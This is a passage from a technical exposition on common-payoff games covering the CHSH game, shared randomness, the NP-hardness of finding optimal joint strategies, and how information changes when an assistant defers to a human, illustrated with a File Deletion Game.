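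A standard example is the CHSH game, named after the physicists John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt, who proposed a related experiment in 1969. Two agents each see one random bit, $x$ for agent 1 and $y$ for agent 2, and each answers 0 or 1. They win by giving different answers if both bits are 1, and the same answer otherwise. Equivalently, they win if the XOR of their answers equals the AND of the bits. There are four equally likely worlds, and the common payoff is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.

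Let $a_0$ and $a_1$ be agent 1's answers to the bits 0 and 1, and let $b_0$ and $b_1$ be agent 2's. To win in every world, the agents would need

$$a_0 = b_0, \qquad a_0 = b_1, \qquad a_1 = b_0, \qquad a_1 \neq b_1.$$

The first three conditions make all four answers equal, which contradicts the last. So deterministic strategies win in at most three of the four worlds. If both agents always answer 0, they win in three, so the highest expected payoff is 3/4.

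Shared random numbers don't help. For each value of the numbers, the agents follow a deterministic joint strategy that wins with probability at most 3/4, so the average over all values can't be higher. The same argument applies to any common-payoff game with a known prior. When players have different payoffs, shared randomness can matter, as in the game of Chicken, where private advice from a mediator gave the players 5 each.

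Quantum particles do help. Suppose that the agents prepare two entangled photons in advance and take one each. Each agent measures the polarization of its photon at an angle of its choice and gets 0 or 1. For a suitable entangled state, the probability that the two results match is $\cos^2(\alpha - \beta)$, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles. Agent 1 measures at 0° if its bit is 0 and at 45° if it is 1. Agent 2 measures at 22.5° if its bit is 0 and at −22.5° if it is 1. Both give their results as answers:

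| Bits | Difference between angles | Answers should | Probability of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 22.5° | match | cos² 22.5° ≈ 0.854 |
| 0, 1 | 22.5° | match | cos² 22.5° ≈ 0.854 |
| 1, 0 | 22.5° | match | cos² 22.5° ≈ 0.854 |
| 1, 1 | 67.5° | differ | 1 − cos² 67.5° ≈ 0.854 |

The agents thus win with a probability of about 0.854. Boris Tsirelson's work from 1980 implies that no quantum strategy can do better. The photons don't let the agents communicate, because each agent's own result is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the other agent does.

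The possible-worlds form can represent this if the measurement angles are already chosen. The modeller adds both measurement results to each world and to the agents' observations, which makes 16 worlds, and takes the prior from quantum theory. The optimal joint strategy is then for both agents to report their results. The prior depends on the angles, however, so if choosing them is part of the problem, the modeller has to specify the quantum strategies separately, because they are not functions from observations to actions.

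### When shared randomness helps

The proof that shared random numbers add nothing relies on averaging over a prior. Without a prior, one might look for a joint strategy whose expected payoff is good for every value of some unknown parameter.

For example, two agents each choose left or right without knowing which side wins. They get 1 if both choose the winning side and 0 otherwise. Any fixed pair of choices gives 0 for at least one winning side. If each agent tosses its own fair coin, they get 1 with probability 1/4 whichever side wins, and no other independent strategies can guarantee more. If they both follow one shared fair coin, that probability rises to 1/2. But if they had a prior that gave each side probability 1/2, both always choosing left would have the same expected payoff as the shared coin.

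Jessica Taylor (2018), in *Buridan's ass in coordination games*, proved a similar result for agents who know the parameter almost exactly. The title refers to a philosophical fable about a donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay because it cannot choose. In the game, two agents each choose X or Y. They get 1 if both choose X, $u$ if both choose Y, and 0 if they differ, where $u$ is between 0 and 2. Each agent sees its own estimate of $u$, drawn independently and uniformly from $[u - \varepsilon, u + \varepsilon]$. If they knew $u$ exactly, they could get $\max(1, u)$.

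Taylor first shows that without shared randomness, no joint strategy can guarantee more than $\max(1, u) - 1/2$ for every $u$, however small $\varepsilon$ is. Let $\tau(u)$ be the probability that agent 1 chooses Y when the parameter is $u$. The noise in the estimate makes $\tau$ a continuous function. There are three cases:

- If $\tau(0)$ is at least 1/2, the agents get at most 1/2 when $u = 0$, since only X pays anything. They could have got 1.
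- If $\tau(2)$ is at most 1/2, they get at most 3/2 when $u = 2$, since agent 1 chooses X at least half the time and X pays at most 1. They could have got 2.
- Otherwise, $\tau$ rises from below 1/2 to above 1/2, so it equals 1/2 for some $u$ in between. The two agents choose independently given $u$, so their actions match with probability exactly 1/2, whatever agent 2 does. They get at most half of $\max(1, u)$, which is at least 1/2 less than they could have got.

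Now suppose that both agents also see the same random number $R$, drawn uniformly from between 0 and 1. Taylor has each agent choose Y if $R < f(v)$, where $v$ is its estimate and

$$f(v) = \frac{v - (1 - \sqrt{\varepsilon})}{2\sqrt{\varepsilon}}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, an agent always chooses X if its estimate is below 0.9 and always chooses Y if it is above 1.1. In between, the probability of choosing Y rises steadily. The two estimates differ by at most 0.02, so the values of $f$ differ by at most 0.1. The agents choose different actions only if $R$ falls between these values, which happens with probability at most 0.1. They may agree on the worse action, but only when $u$ is close to 1, where X and Y pay nearly the same. The expected payoff is at least $\max(1, u) - 2\sqrt{\varepsilon} - \varepsilon$ for every $u$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the shortfall is at most 0.21, and it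 approaches 0 as the estimates become more precise.

Commenters objected that this has little to do with randomness. If nobody picks $u$ to defeat the agents, they can average over its possible values and have no use for $R$. If an adversary does pick $u$, $R$ is useful only because the agents share something the adversary does not know. One commenter asked why the agents couldn't agree on $R = 0.5$ in advance.

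Agreeing on a fixed $R$ produces an ordinary pair of strategies, so by the first result it fails badly for some $u$. A random $R$ also fails for some $u$, but it is unlikely to fail for any particular $u$ fixed before the draw. Taylor accepts that agents with a prior over $u$ don't need to randomize. The guarantee is useful against an adversary and when a good prior is hard to specify. Taylor compares this to the sorting algorithm Quicksort, where the dividing elements can be chosen at random or based on the expected inputs. Using the expected inputs works better if the expectations are accurate, while random choice is simpler and works well on any input.

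### Escaping a bad equilibrium

In August 2018, Taylor also described a way for agents in a common-payoff game to approach the optimum through changes by one agent at a time. They play many practice rounds. In each round, a shared random number selects one agent, and all the others repeat their last action. If the last payoff was $U$, the selected agent picks a new action uniformly at random with probability

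$$e^{-\alpha (U - u_{\min})},$$

and otherwise repeats its last action too. Here $u_{\min}$ is the lowest possible payoff, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the agents choose in advance. They rarely change anything when the payoff is high, but they sometimes make a change that lowers it, which best replies never do.

In the long run, the probability of each joint action $a$ is proportional to $e^{\alpha U(a)}$. To see why, take two joint actions $a$ and $a'$ that differ only in agent $i$'s action. If the probabilities have this form, the chance of being at $a$ and then moving to $a'$ is proportional to

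$$e^{\alpha U(a)} \cdot e^{-\alpha (U(a) - u_{\min})} = e^{\alpha u_{\min}}.$$

The payoff $U(a)$ cancels out, so moves from $a'$ to $a$ are as frequent as moves from $a$ to $a'$, and the probabilities do not change. The agents can get from any joint action to any other, so they approach these probabilities wherever they start. They can bring their long-run expected payoff as close to the optimum as they like by making $\alpha$ large enough.

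We can apply this to the File Deletion Game by treating each of the 36 deterministic joint strategies as a joint action and using its expected payoff as $U$. The lowest is −5/4. The agents can now leave the equilibrium worth 3/4, but it may take a long time:

| $\alpha$ | Long-run share of rounds at the optimum | Average wait at 3/4 for a new random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 400 rounds |
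| 5 | 87% | 22,000 rounds |
| 10 | 99.3% | 485 million rounds |

When a commenter raised this problem, Taylor replied that the aim was to solve a theoretical problem, not to produce a practical algorithm. The method also depends on the agents sharing the same payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, if each agent changes its action more often when its own payoff is low, the agents end up defecting most of the time.

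## How hard it is to compute the best joint strategy

Agents who take turns choosing best replies can get stuck at a poor equilibrium, and random changes may need hundreds of millions of rounds to leave it. Comparing all joint strategies always works, but their number grows exponentially with the number of observations. Chu and Halpern proved that finding the optimal joint strategy is NP-complete, even for two agents who share a payoff and act once each, so almost certainly no method is both fast and always right.

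### NP-completeness

In complexity theory, an algorithm counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or cube. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can answer. NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a polynomial-time algorithm can check. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP has a polynomial-time translation into it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

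A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, but nobody has proved it. Trevisan (2004), in *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, says that hundreds of important optimization problems are NP-hard, and thinks it unlikely that any of them has an efficient exact algorithm.

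Chu and Halpern turn the problem into a yes-or-no question by asking whether some joint strategy has an expected payoff of at least 1. This question is in NP because such a strategy is a short proof that the answer is yes, and it can be checked by adding up one term for each world. They show that the question is also NP-hard by translating 3SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem, into it.

### Turning a formula into a game

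3SAT is about logical formulas such as

$$(z_1 \lor \neg z_2 \lor z_3) \land (z_2 \lor z_4 \lor \neg z_1),$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\neg$ means "not". Each bracket is a clause, and each clause has three literals, which are variables or negated variables. The question is whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to the variables makes every clause true. Assume that the three variables in a clause are always different.

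In Chu and Halpern's game, Nature picks one of the $n$ clauses and one of its three literals, so there are $3n$ equally likely worlds. Agent 1 sees which variable the literal contains, but not the clause or whether the variable is negated, and answers "true" or "false". Agent 2 sees the clause, but not which literal Nature picked, and names one of its literals. Both agents get 3 if agent 2 names Nature's literal and agent 1's answer makes that literal true. Otherwise they get 0.

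The formula above is Chu and Halpern's own example. It gives six worlds, each with probability 1/6:

| Clause | Nature's literal | Agent 1 sees | Agent 2 sees | Joint action that pays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $z_1$ | $z_1$ | clause 1 | true, names $z_1$ |
| 1 | $\neg z_2$ | $z_2$ | clause 1 | false, names $\neg z_2$ |
| 1 | $z_3$ | $z_3$ | clause 1 | true, names $z_3$ |
| 2 | $z_2$ | $z_2$ | clause 2 | true, names $z_2$ |
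| 2 | $z_4$ | $z_4$ | clause 2 | true, names $z_4$ |
| 2 | $\neg z_1$ | $z_1$ | clause 2 | false, names $\neg z_1$ |

A strategy for agent 1 gives one answer for each variable, so it is a truth assignment. Suppose agent 1 always answers "true", and agent 2 names $z_1$ in clause 1 and $z_2$ in clause 2. They get 3 in the first and fourth worlds, for an expected payoff of 1/6 × 3 + 1/6 × 3 = 1. If agent 2 instead names $\neg z_2$ in clause 1, the expected payoff falls to 1/2, because $\neg z_2$ is false under agent 1's assignment.

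Agent 2 has nine strategies, one for each pair of literals. Two of them can't reach a payoff of 1, since no assignment makes both $z_1$ and $\neg z_1$ true, or both $\neg z_2$ and $z_2$. Each of the other seven fixes agent 1's answers for two variables and leaves the other two free. So 7 × 4 = 28 of the 144 joint strategies are optimal.

### The best payoff as a fraction of clauses

In any such game, agent 2's choice for a clause matches Nature's literal in exactly one of that clause's three worlds. The clause therefore adds 1/(3*n*) × 3 = 1/*n* to the expected payoff if the named literal is true under agent 1's assignment, and 0 if it is false. Agent 2's best reply is to name a true literal wherever there is one. If $\alpha$ stands for agent 1's assignment, the best expected payoff is

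$$\max_{\vec{S}} \mathbf{E}^{\mathrm{PAY}}(\vec{S}) = \max_{\alpha} \frac{\text{number of clauses that } \alpha \text{ makes true}}{n}.$$

This is the largest fraction of clauses that a single assignment can make true. It equals 1 if the formula is satisfiable (some assignment makes all the clauses true) and is at most $1 - 1/n$ otherwise. An algorithm that could quickly tell whether the agents can reach 1 would therefore solve 3SAT quickly.

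For example, three variables can form eight clauses that differ only in which variables they negate. Every assignment makes exactly one of the eight false, so the best expected payoff in the resulting game is 7/8.

The game can also have poor equilibria. In the two-clause example, suppose agent 1 makes $z_1$ true and the other variables false, and agent 2 names $z_1$ for clause 1 and $\neg z_1$ for clause 2. The expected payoff is 1/2. Agent 2 can't gain, because its literal for clause 1 is already true and every literal in clause 2 is false. Agent 1 can't gain either, because making $z_1$ false would make agent 2's literal for clause 2 true but its literal for clause 1 false, and agent 2 names no other variable.

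### Approximation is hard too

Chu and Halpern remark that essentially the same argument shows that it is hard to find a strategy within a fixed fraction of the optimum. But the argument needs something more because, as Trevisan explains, the standard translation of NP problems into 3SAT produces formulas in which it is easy to make all clauses but one true. In the corresponding games, it would be easy to get a payoff of $1 - 1/n$, which is nearly optimal when $n$ is large.

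Håstad (2001) proves in *Some Optimal Inapproximability Results* that, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas with three literals per clause from formulas in which no assignment makes more than $7/8 + \varepsilon$ of the clauses true. The best payoff in the game equals the largest fraction of clauses that an assignment can make true, so it is also NP-hard to distinguish games with a best payoff of 1 from games with a best payoff of at most $7/8 + \varepsilon$. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fraction of the best payoff above 7/8 in these games.

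On the other hand, 7/8 is easy to guarantee. If agent 1 answers at random, each clause is false with probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8, so on average 7/8 of the clauses are true. The designer can fix agent 1's answers one variable at a time, each time choosing an answer that keeps this average from falling. This produces a deterministic assignment that makes at least 7/8 of the clauses true.

In common-payoff games generally, it is hard to guarantee any fixed fraction of the best payoff, however small. Håstad's proof uses a similar game in which one agent sees a clause and gives values to all three of its variables, while the other sees one of these variables and gives it a value. They win if the clause is true and their values for the shared variable match. If the formula is satisfiable, they can always win. If the best assignment makes only a fraction $c$ of the clauses true, they win with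 probability at most $1 - (1-c)/3$. When the second agent's assignment makes a clause false, the first agent has to change at least one of its values to make the clause true, and Nature picks that variable with probability at least 1/3.

Suppose the agents play $u$ copies of this game at once. Each agent sees all its clauses or variables before answering, and the agents win only if they win every copy. A theorem Ran Raz published in 1998 implies that, if the agents can't always win a single copy, their best chance of winning all $u$ falls exponentially with $u$. The number of worlds is $(3n)^u$, which is polynomial in $n$ for any fixed $u$. A large enough fixed $u$ therefore gives games where it is NP-hard to tell a best payoff of 1 from one below 1%, or below any other fixed fraction.

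These results assume that zero is a meaningful payoff. Adding 99 to every payoff in the repeated game leaves the ranking of strategies unchanged but makes every joint strategy worth at least 99% of the optimum.

### When the problem is easy

If the game is given as a payoff matrix with common payoffs, scanning for the largest entry finds the best joint strategy. This is consistent with the NP-completeness result because the matrix can be exponentially larger than the description, so the scan can take exponential time relative to the size of the description.

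Some questions about equilibria can be hard even when the game is given as a matrix. Chu and Halpern cite a 1989 result by Gilboa and Zemel that, when agents' payoffs may differ, it is NP-complete to decide whether a matrix has a Nash equilibrium that gives every agent at least $r$. Ghosh and Hollender (2024), in *The Complexity of Symmetric Bimatrix Games with Common Payoffs*, study two agents with the same payoff and interchangeable roles. Finding an equilibrium in which both use the same randomized strategy is complete for the class CLS, which probably means that no polynomial-time algorithm exists. Requiring one shared strategy is natural when the agents are identical copies of a program and cannot take different roles.

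Several kinds of game are easy even without a matrix:

- **One agent.** The agent can choose its action for each observation separately, as in finding a best reply.
- **One world.** The agents scan the payoffs in that world for the largest and take the joint action that gives it. Chu and Halpern note that this works for any number of agents.
- **One agent always knows what the other sees.** Suppose agent 1 can always tell what agent 2 has observed. For each observation and action of agent 2, the designer finds agent 1's best action for each of its compatible observations, then compares the totals for agent 2's actions.
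- **One of two agents has few observations.** The designer tries all of that agent's strategies and works out the other's best reply to each. In the File Deletion Game, this means trying the human's four strategies.

The hard games therefore have a hidden state and at least two agents who each make many different observations, and neither always knows what the other sees.

### Results from the 1980s

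Researchers in control theory and computer science had reached similar conclusions earlier. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1982), in *On the Complexity of Designing Distributed Protocols*, consider two agents who can't communicate. For each pair of observations, a specification lists which pairs of decisions are acceptable. The problem is to decide whether the agents have strategies that always meet the specification. It involves no probabilities, but it is equivalent to asking whether the best expected payoff is 1 in a common-payoff game where the payoff is 1 for acceptable pairs of decisions and 0 for all others, and every possible pair of observations has a positive probability.

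If both agents have two choices, an algorithm can solve this in linear time. Each entry of a strategy is a true-or-false variable, and each unacceptable pair of decisions rules out one combination of two variables. The result is a 2SAT problem, which is like 3SAT but with two literals per clause. It is easy because fixing one variable forces others. In the CHSH game, for example, fixing one answer forces the other three, and the four answers together violate the last of the four conditions for always winning.

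If one agent has two choices and the other has three, the problem is NP-complete. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis prove this by encoding each pair of variables in a 3SAT formula with ten extra clauses. Changing the payoffs in Chu and Halpern's game gives a shorter proof. In the changed game, every joint action is acceptable unless agent 2 names Nature's literal and agent 1's answer makes it false. The agents can then meet the specification in every world exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

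Tsitsiklis and Athans (1985), in *On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems*, add that three agents with two choices each are already enough for NP-completeness. For two agents, they also take into account how much each can infer about what the other sees. An agent who reads 20 degrees on a thermometer might know that the other's thermometer shows 19, 20 or 21, for example. The problem of always meeting a specification then divides into easy and hard cases:

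| Restriction on the game | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| One agent has a single choice, or always knows what the other sees | Polynomial time |
| Both agents have two choices | Polynomial time |
| Each agent considers at most two of the other's observations possible | Polynomial time |
| One agent has two choices, and the other considers at most two of its observations possible | Polynomial time |
| Agent 1 has three choices and considers up to three of agent 2's observations possible, while agent 2 has two choices and considers up to two of agent 1's possible | NP-complete |

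Maximizing an expected payoff is harder than always meeting a specification. Tsitsiklis and Athans prove that it is NP-hard even if both agents have two choices and the only payoffs are 0 and 1. They start from the problem of making as many two-literal clauses true as possible, which is NP-complete although 2SAT is easy. Each agent gets its own copy of every variable. Some pairs of observations have high probabilities, so the agents lose a lot of expected payoff if they treat the copies inconsistently. The clauses are represented by other pairs, which have low probabilities.

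Their proof concerns two sensors that each send one bit to a central processor, which has to decide between two hypotheses. The problem is hard even if both readings together would reveal the true hypothesis. It is easy if the readings are independent given the true hypothesis, because each sensor can then rank its readings by how strongly they favour one hypothesis and send a 1 for all readings above some threshold. With 20 possible readings per sensor, each sensor has 21 possible thresholds, which leaves 441 pairs of strategies to compare instead of $2^{40}$, or about a trillion.

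This setting is the possible-worlds form with common payoffs after merging, so Tsitsiklis and Athans had already proved the hardness result that Chu and Halpern published in 2001. Chu and Halpern's proof is much simpler, though they cite neither of the earlier papers. According to Tsitsiklis and Athans, the problem is hard because there is no simple test for whether an equilibrium is optimal.

### At most two possible worlds

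In Chu and Halpern's game, agent 2 always considers three worlds possible, but agent 1 may consider many, because a variable can occur in many clauses. Chu and Halpern note that the problem stays NP-complete even if neither agent considers more than three worlds possible, since one can rewrite any formula so that each variable occurs in at most three clauses. They leave open the case where neither agent considers more than two worlds possible.

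A polynomial-time algorithm can find the best joint strategy for two agents. It uses a graph with a node for each observation of each agent and an edge for each world, joining the two observations that the agents make in it. Worlds that join the same pair of observations are merged into one edge. Every node has at most two edges, so the graph consists of separate paths and cycles. The expected payoff is a sum over edges, and each edge's term depends only on the actions at its two ends, so the designer can solve each path and cycle separately.

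Take a path with observations $v_0, v_1, \ldots, v_k$, and let world $w_t$ join $v_{t-1}$ to $v_t$. Write $g_t(b, a)$ for $\Pr(w_t)$ times the common payoff in $w_t$ when the action is $b$ at $v_{t-1}$ and $a$ at $v_t$. Let $M_t(a)$ be the most that the first $t$ worlds can contribute if the action at $v_t$ is $a$. Then $M_0(a) = 0$ and

$$M_t(a) = \max_b \bigl[ M_{t-1}(b) + g_t(b, a) \bigr].$$

The largest value of $M_k(a)$ is the best total for the path. The designer can trace the optimal actions back from the end by recording which $b$ gave each maximum. On a cycle, the designer fixes the action at one node, which turns the cycle into a path that begins and ends there, and repeats the calculation for each action at that node.

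The File Deletion Game is a cycle of four worlds that links the observations in the order 1.0, legacy, 2.0, modern and back to 1.0. The table shows the calculation for both actions at 1.0. Each row gives the best total so far for each action at that point.

| | Refuse on 1.0 | Allow on 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Legacy: run, ask, stop** | 0.75, 0, 0 | 0.75, 0.75, 0 |
| **2.0: allow, refuse** | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.75 |
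| **Modern: run, ask, stop** | 1.75, 1.75, 0.5 | 2, 1.75, 0.75 |
| **After adding the world (1.0, modern)** | 0.5, **1.75**, 0.5 | **0.75**, 0.5, **0.75** |

For instance, the 2 in the third row comes from running modern code on version 2.0, which adds 1.25 to the 0.75 for refusing there. The best total is 1.75, and tracing it back gives the optimal joint strategy: run legacy code, ask about modern code and allow only on version 2.0. If the human must allow on 1.0, the best total is 0.75, which is also the payoff of one of the poorer equilibria.

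The number of steps is at most proportional to $|W| \cdot |A_1| \cdot |A_2|$ for paths, with another factor of $|A_1|$ or $|A_2|$ for cycles. Tsitsiklis and Athans use the same graph and a similar calculation to decide whether two agents can always meet a specification. Replacing the test "is there an acceptable action?" with a maximum is enough to handle expected payoffs.

Large observation cells do not by themselves make a game hard. If the graph has no cycles, the designer can work inwards from its ends in the same way, however many edges meet at a node. If it has a few cycles, the designer can break them all by fixing the actions at a few nodes, though each extra node multiplies the work by the number of actions there. Tsitsiklis and Athans also give a polynomial-time method for games where the two agents' observations are numbered 1 to $n$ and never differ by more than a fixed amount,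 as when both agents measure the same quantity with a bounded error.

With three agents, however, the problem is NP-complete even if no agent ever considers more than two worlds possible. A 3SAT formula can be translated into a game in which each clause is a world. Each agent sees one of the clause's variables, and the agents win if their answers make the clause true. Every occurrence of a variable has its own observation. Additional worlds, in which the agents win only if all their answers match, link the occurrences of each variable. Every link also has an extra world in the middle, where two agents' answers have to match. The worlds and links then form a bipartite graph in which at most three links meet at any world. By a theorem of Dénes Kőnig, the links can be given three colours so that no two of the same colour meet. The colours determine which agent makes which observation. Each observation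 occurs in at most two worlds, and the agents can win in every world exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

*A note on the complexity of determining optimal strategies in games* (Woeginger, 2003) answers a complexity question that Chu and Halpern left open.

### What to do in practice

NP-completeness concerns the worst case. Chu and Halpern take hope from successes in solving other NP-complete problems, and Tsitsiklis and Athans observe that average performance may matter more in practice but is harder to analyse. A designer can start by merging worlds and drawing the graph of observations, since separate parts of the graph can be solved separately. If one agent has few strategies, trying them all gives an exact answer. Otherwise, the designer can start from many different joint strategies, repeatedly replace each agent's strategy in turn with a best reply to the others, and keep the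 best result, though there is no guarantee of how close it is to the optimum.

More recent exact methods exploit the overlap in what the agents know. In *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study two opposing teams whose members share a payoff but can't communicate during play, as in bridge. They treat each team as a single player who forgets one member's private information when it is another member's turn. They then convert the game into an equivalent one in which no player forgets anything, so that standard algorithms apply.

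The cost depends on a number $k$ that measures how much the teammates' information differs. If the original tree has $|H|$ nodes and at most $b$ actions at each, the size of the new representation is at most proportional to

$$|H| \cdot (b+1)^{k+1}.$$

With $b = 3$, the second factor is 16 for $k = 1$ and about 4 million for $k = 10$. In experiments on standard test games, the method was much faster than earlier ones when $k$ was low. Carminati and colleagues also prove that, under a standard assumption somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, no algorithm can have a running time that is a polynomial in $|H|$ multiplied by a factor that depends only on $k$, even with a single team and no opponent.

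Tsitsiklis and Athans suggest another way to make the problem easier, which is to let the agents exchange messages even where they could in principle do without them. If the agents share everything they see, the designer only has to choose the best joint action for each combination of observations. The messages may not raise the highest possible payoff, but they can make it much easier to find a strategy that achieves it.

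## Changing what the agents observe

If agents tell each other what they have seen, they know more, but the worlds, the prior and the payoffs stay the same. In possible-worlds form, the modeller represents this by changing only $\mathrm{OBS}$, so any change in the best payoff comes from the information alone. The comparison is harder with a payoff matrix, because an agent with different observations has different strategies, so the matrix gets new rows or columns.

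Bergemann and Morris (2016), in *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, divide games in the same way. Their *basic game* consists of the actions, the states that affect payoffs, the payoff functions and a common prior over the states. Their *information structure* consists of the signals that players can receive and the probability of each combination of signals in each state, so signals can be noisy. To add a noisy signal in possible-worlds form, the modeller has to split worlds, as with the machine and its two sensors. The comparison is still fair if each part of a split world keeps the original world's payoffs and the parts' probabilities add up to the original world's probability.

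### What the observations in the File Deletion Game are worth

In the File Deletion Game, the human sees the version of the operating system and the assistant sees the type of code. The modeller can take away either observation by replacing it with a blank in all four worlds, or give both agents both facts. The best expected payoffs are:

| Who observes what | Where the code runs | Best expected payoff |
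|---|---|---|
| Nobody observes anything | All four worlds | (3 − 5 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1/2 |
| Only the assistant observes, and decides alone | All four worlds | 1/2 |
| Only the human observes, and decides alone | Both worlds with version 2.0 | (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 |
| Each observes its own fact | All except (1.0, modern) | (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4 |
| Both observe both facts | (1.0, legacy) and (2.0, modern) | (3 + 5)/4 = 2 |

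The value of an agent's observation depends on what the other agents see. On its own, the assistant's observation adds nothing to the expected payoff. Running legacy code has an expected payoff of 1 and running modern code has an expected payoff of 0, so an assistant that decides alone can do no better than run everything. But if the human sees the version, the assistant's observation adds 3/4, because the assistant can use it to decide when to ask.

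The same method gives the value of a more reliable check of the code. Suppose that the assistant misreads the type of code with probability $e$, whatever the version, and that the agents keep their optimal joint strategy: run legacy code, ask about modern code and allow only on version 2.0. On version 2.0, the code runs whatever the assistant reads, so errors do no harm. On version 1.0, an error means either running modern code, which costs 5, or failing to run legacy code, which forgoes 3. The expected payoff is

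$$\frac{7}{4} - \frac{5e + 3e}{4} = \frac{7}{4} - 2e.$$

If the reading is wrong 10% of the time, the expected payoff is 1.55, so a perfect check would be worth 0.2. If it is wrong more than 3/8 of the time, the agents do better if the assistant always asks, which gives an expected payoff of 1. The reading is then worth nothing, even though it still carries some information about the code.

### With a common payoff, better information never hurts

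Call a new observation function $\mathrm{OBS}'$ *finer* than $\mathrm{OBS}$ if each agent could work out its old observation from its new one. That is, for each agent $i$ there is a function $f_i$ such that, in every world $w$,

$$\mathrm{OBS}(w, i) = f_i(\mathrm{OBS}'(w, i)).$$

Each new observation cell then lies inside an old one. In a common-payoff game, a finer observation function never lowers the highest expected payoff. To prove this, let $(S_1, \ldots, S_n)$ be an optimal joint strategy under $\mathrm{OBS}$. Under $\mathrm{OBS}'$, each agent can work out its old observation $f_i(o)$ from its new observation $o$ and take the action $S_i'(o) = S_i(f_i(o))$. Every agent then acts as before in every world, so the expected payoff is the same and the optimum under $\mathrm{OBS}'$ is at least as high.

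Information can also get worse through noise, as when the assistant misreads the code. A *garbling* replaces the agents' observations with new ones, drawn at random with probabilities that depend only on the old ones. It is *independent* if each agent's new observation depends only on that agent's old one and that agent's own noise. It is *coordinated* if it is a random mixture of independent garblings, so that the noise can also depend on a shared random number that is statistically independent of the world.

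*Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010) ranks information structures by the highest payoff the players can reach. In the version Garber and colleagues use, structure 1 is at least as good as structure 2 in every game exactly when structure 2 is a coordinated garbling of structure 1.

One direction is easy to prove. Agents with structure 1 can add the noise themselves, using their own random numbers and a shared one, and then play the best joint strategy for structure 2, which gives them the same expected payoff as they would get with structure 2. When all agents have the same payoff, randomizing can't beat the best deterministic joint strategy, so the optimum for structure 1 is at least as high as for structure 2.

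A garbling that is not coordinated can raise the expected payoff, as an example from Garber and colleagues shows. There are two hidden digits, each 1 or 2 with equal probability. Running some code has a payoff of 2 if the digits differ and −1 if they are the same. If the human sees one digit and the assistant sees the other, the best they can do is run the code in three of the four worlds, for an expected payoff of 3/4. If instead the human sees only whether the digits differ and the assistant sees nothing, the expected payoff rises to 1, because the assistant can ask the human, who always knows the right answer. The new observations are a garbling of the old ones, but the garbling is not coordinated, because the human's new observation depends on the assistant's old one. It therefore passes information from one agent to the other.

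### When an assistant should ask

Garber and colleagues study how these changes affect the assistant's willingness to defer, which means asking the human and accepting the answer. They call an agent's observation *redundant* if it gives no information about the state beyond what the other agent's observation gives. If the assistant's observation is redundant, there is an optimal joint strategy in which the assistant always asks. If the human's is redundant, there is one in which the assistant never asks. In both cases, the better-informed agent can decide alone, even if it does not know the whole state.

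This generalizes a 2017 result by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In their off-switch game, the human knows their own preferences and everything the assistant knows, so the assistant can always defer.

One might expect the assistant to ask more often as the human learns more. But in a variant of the File Deletion Game, the opposite happens. There are now three versions of the operating system and two types of code, which make six equally likely worlds. The assistant sees the type of code. Running the code pays:

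| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | +3 |
| **Version 2.0** | +3 | +3 |

Suppose first that the human sees only whether the version starts with 1 or 2. In the optimal joint strategy, the assistant always asks and the human allows only on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

If the human sees the full version number, the best payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant now asks only about code B and runs code A without asking. When asked, the human allows the code to run on versions 1.1 and 2.0. The code then runs in every world except the one with a payoff of −5.

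The assistant stops asking about code A because the human can't tell from the question which code it is about. On version 1.1, the human would like to allow code B and refuse code A. If the assistant always asked, the human would have to give the same answer for both, and the best expected payoff would be 7/6. If the assistant asks only about code B, the human can infer that any question is about code B. Code A then also runs on version 1.1, but the agents lose less from this than they gain elsewhere.

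Making the assistant less informed can also make it ask less. In another example, a programmer is a novice or an expert, with equal probability, and knows which. The programmer's code has few, some or many bugs, also with equal probability. An assistant that tries to fix them may introduce new ones, so the payoffs for trying are:

| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Novice** | +2 | +3 | +4 |
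| **Expert** | −4 | −1 | +2 |

If the assistant can tell all three cases apart, it asks when there are few or some bugs and goes ahead when there are many. When asked, the programmer allows the attempt only if they are a novice. The assistant then acts in exactly the four worlds with a positive payoff, for an expected payoff of 11/6. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it does best to go ahead in both cases and ask only when there are few bugs. The expected payoff falls to 5/3, and the assistant asks in a third of cases instead of two thirds.

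In both examples, better information raises the payoff, as the theorem requires. The agents can now act in a set of worlds that they could not single out before. Whether they ask more or less often as a result depends on the payoffs.

Messages can have similar effects. If the assistant can report everything it sees, the human can decide alone. With fewer messages, the assistant may ask less than it would with none. Garber and colleagues describe a game in which the assistant makes one of three observations, two of which have probability $p$ each. If it can't send messages, it always asks. If it can send one of two messages, it uses them to tell the human which of the two rarer observations it has made, and acts without asking on the third. It then asks with probability only $2p$, which can be as small as one likes. (With the printed payoffs, a strategy of always asking does equally well,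 but raising the payoff of $1/(1-2p)$ to $1.5/(1-2p)$ breaks the tie.)

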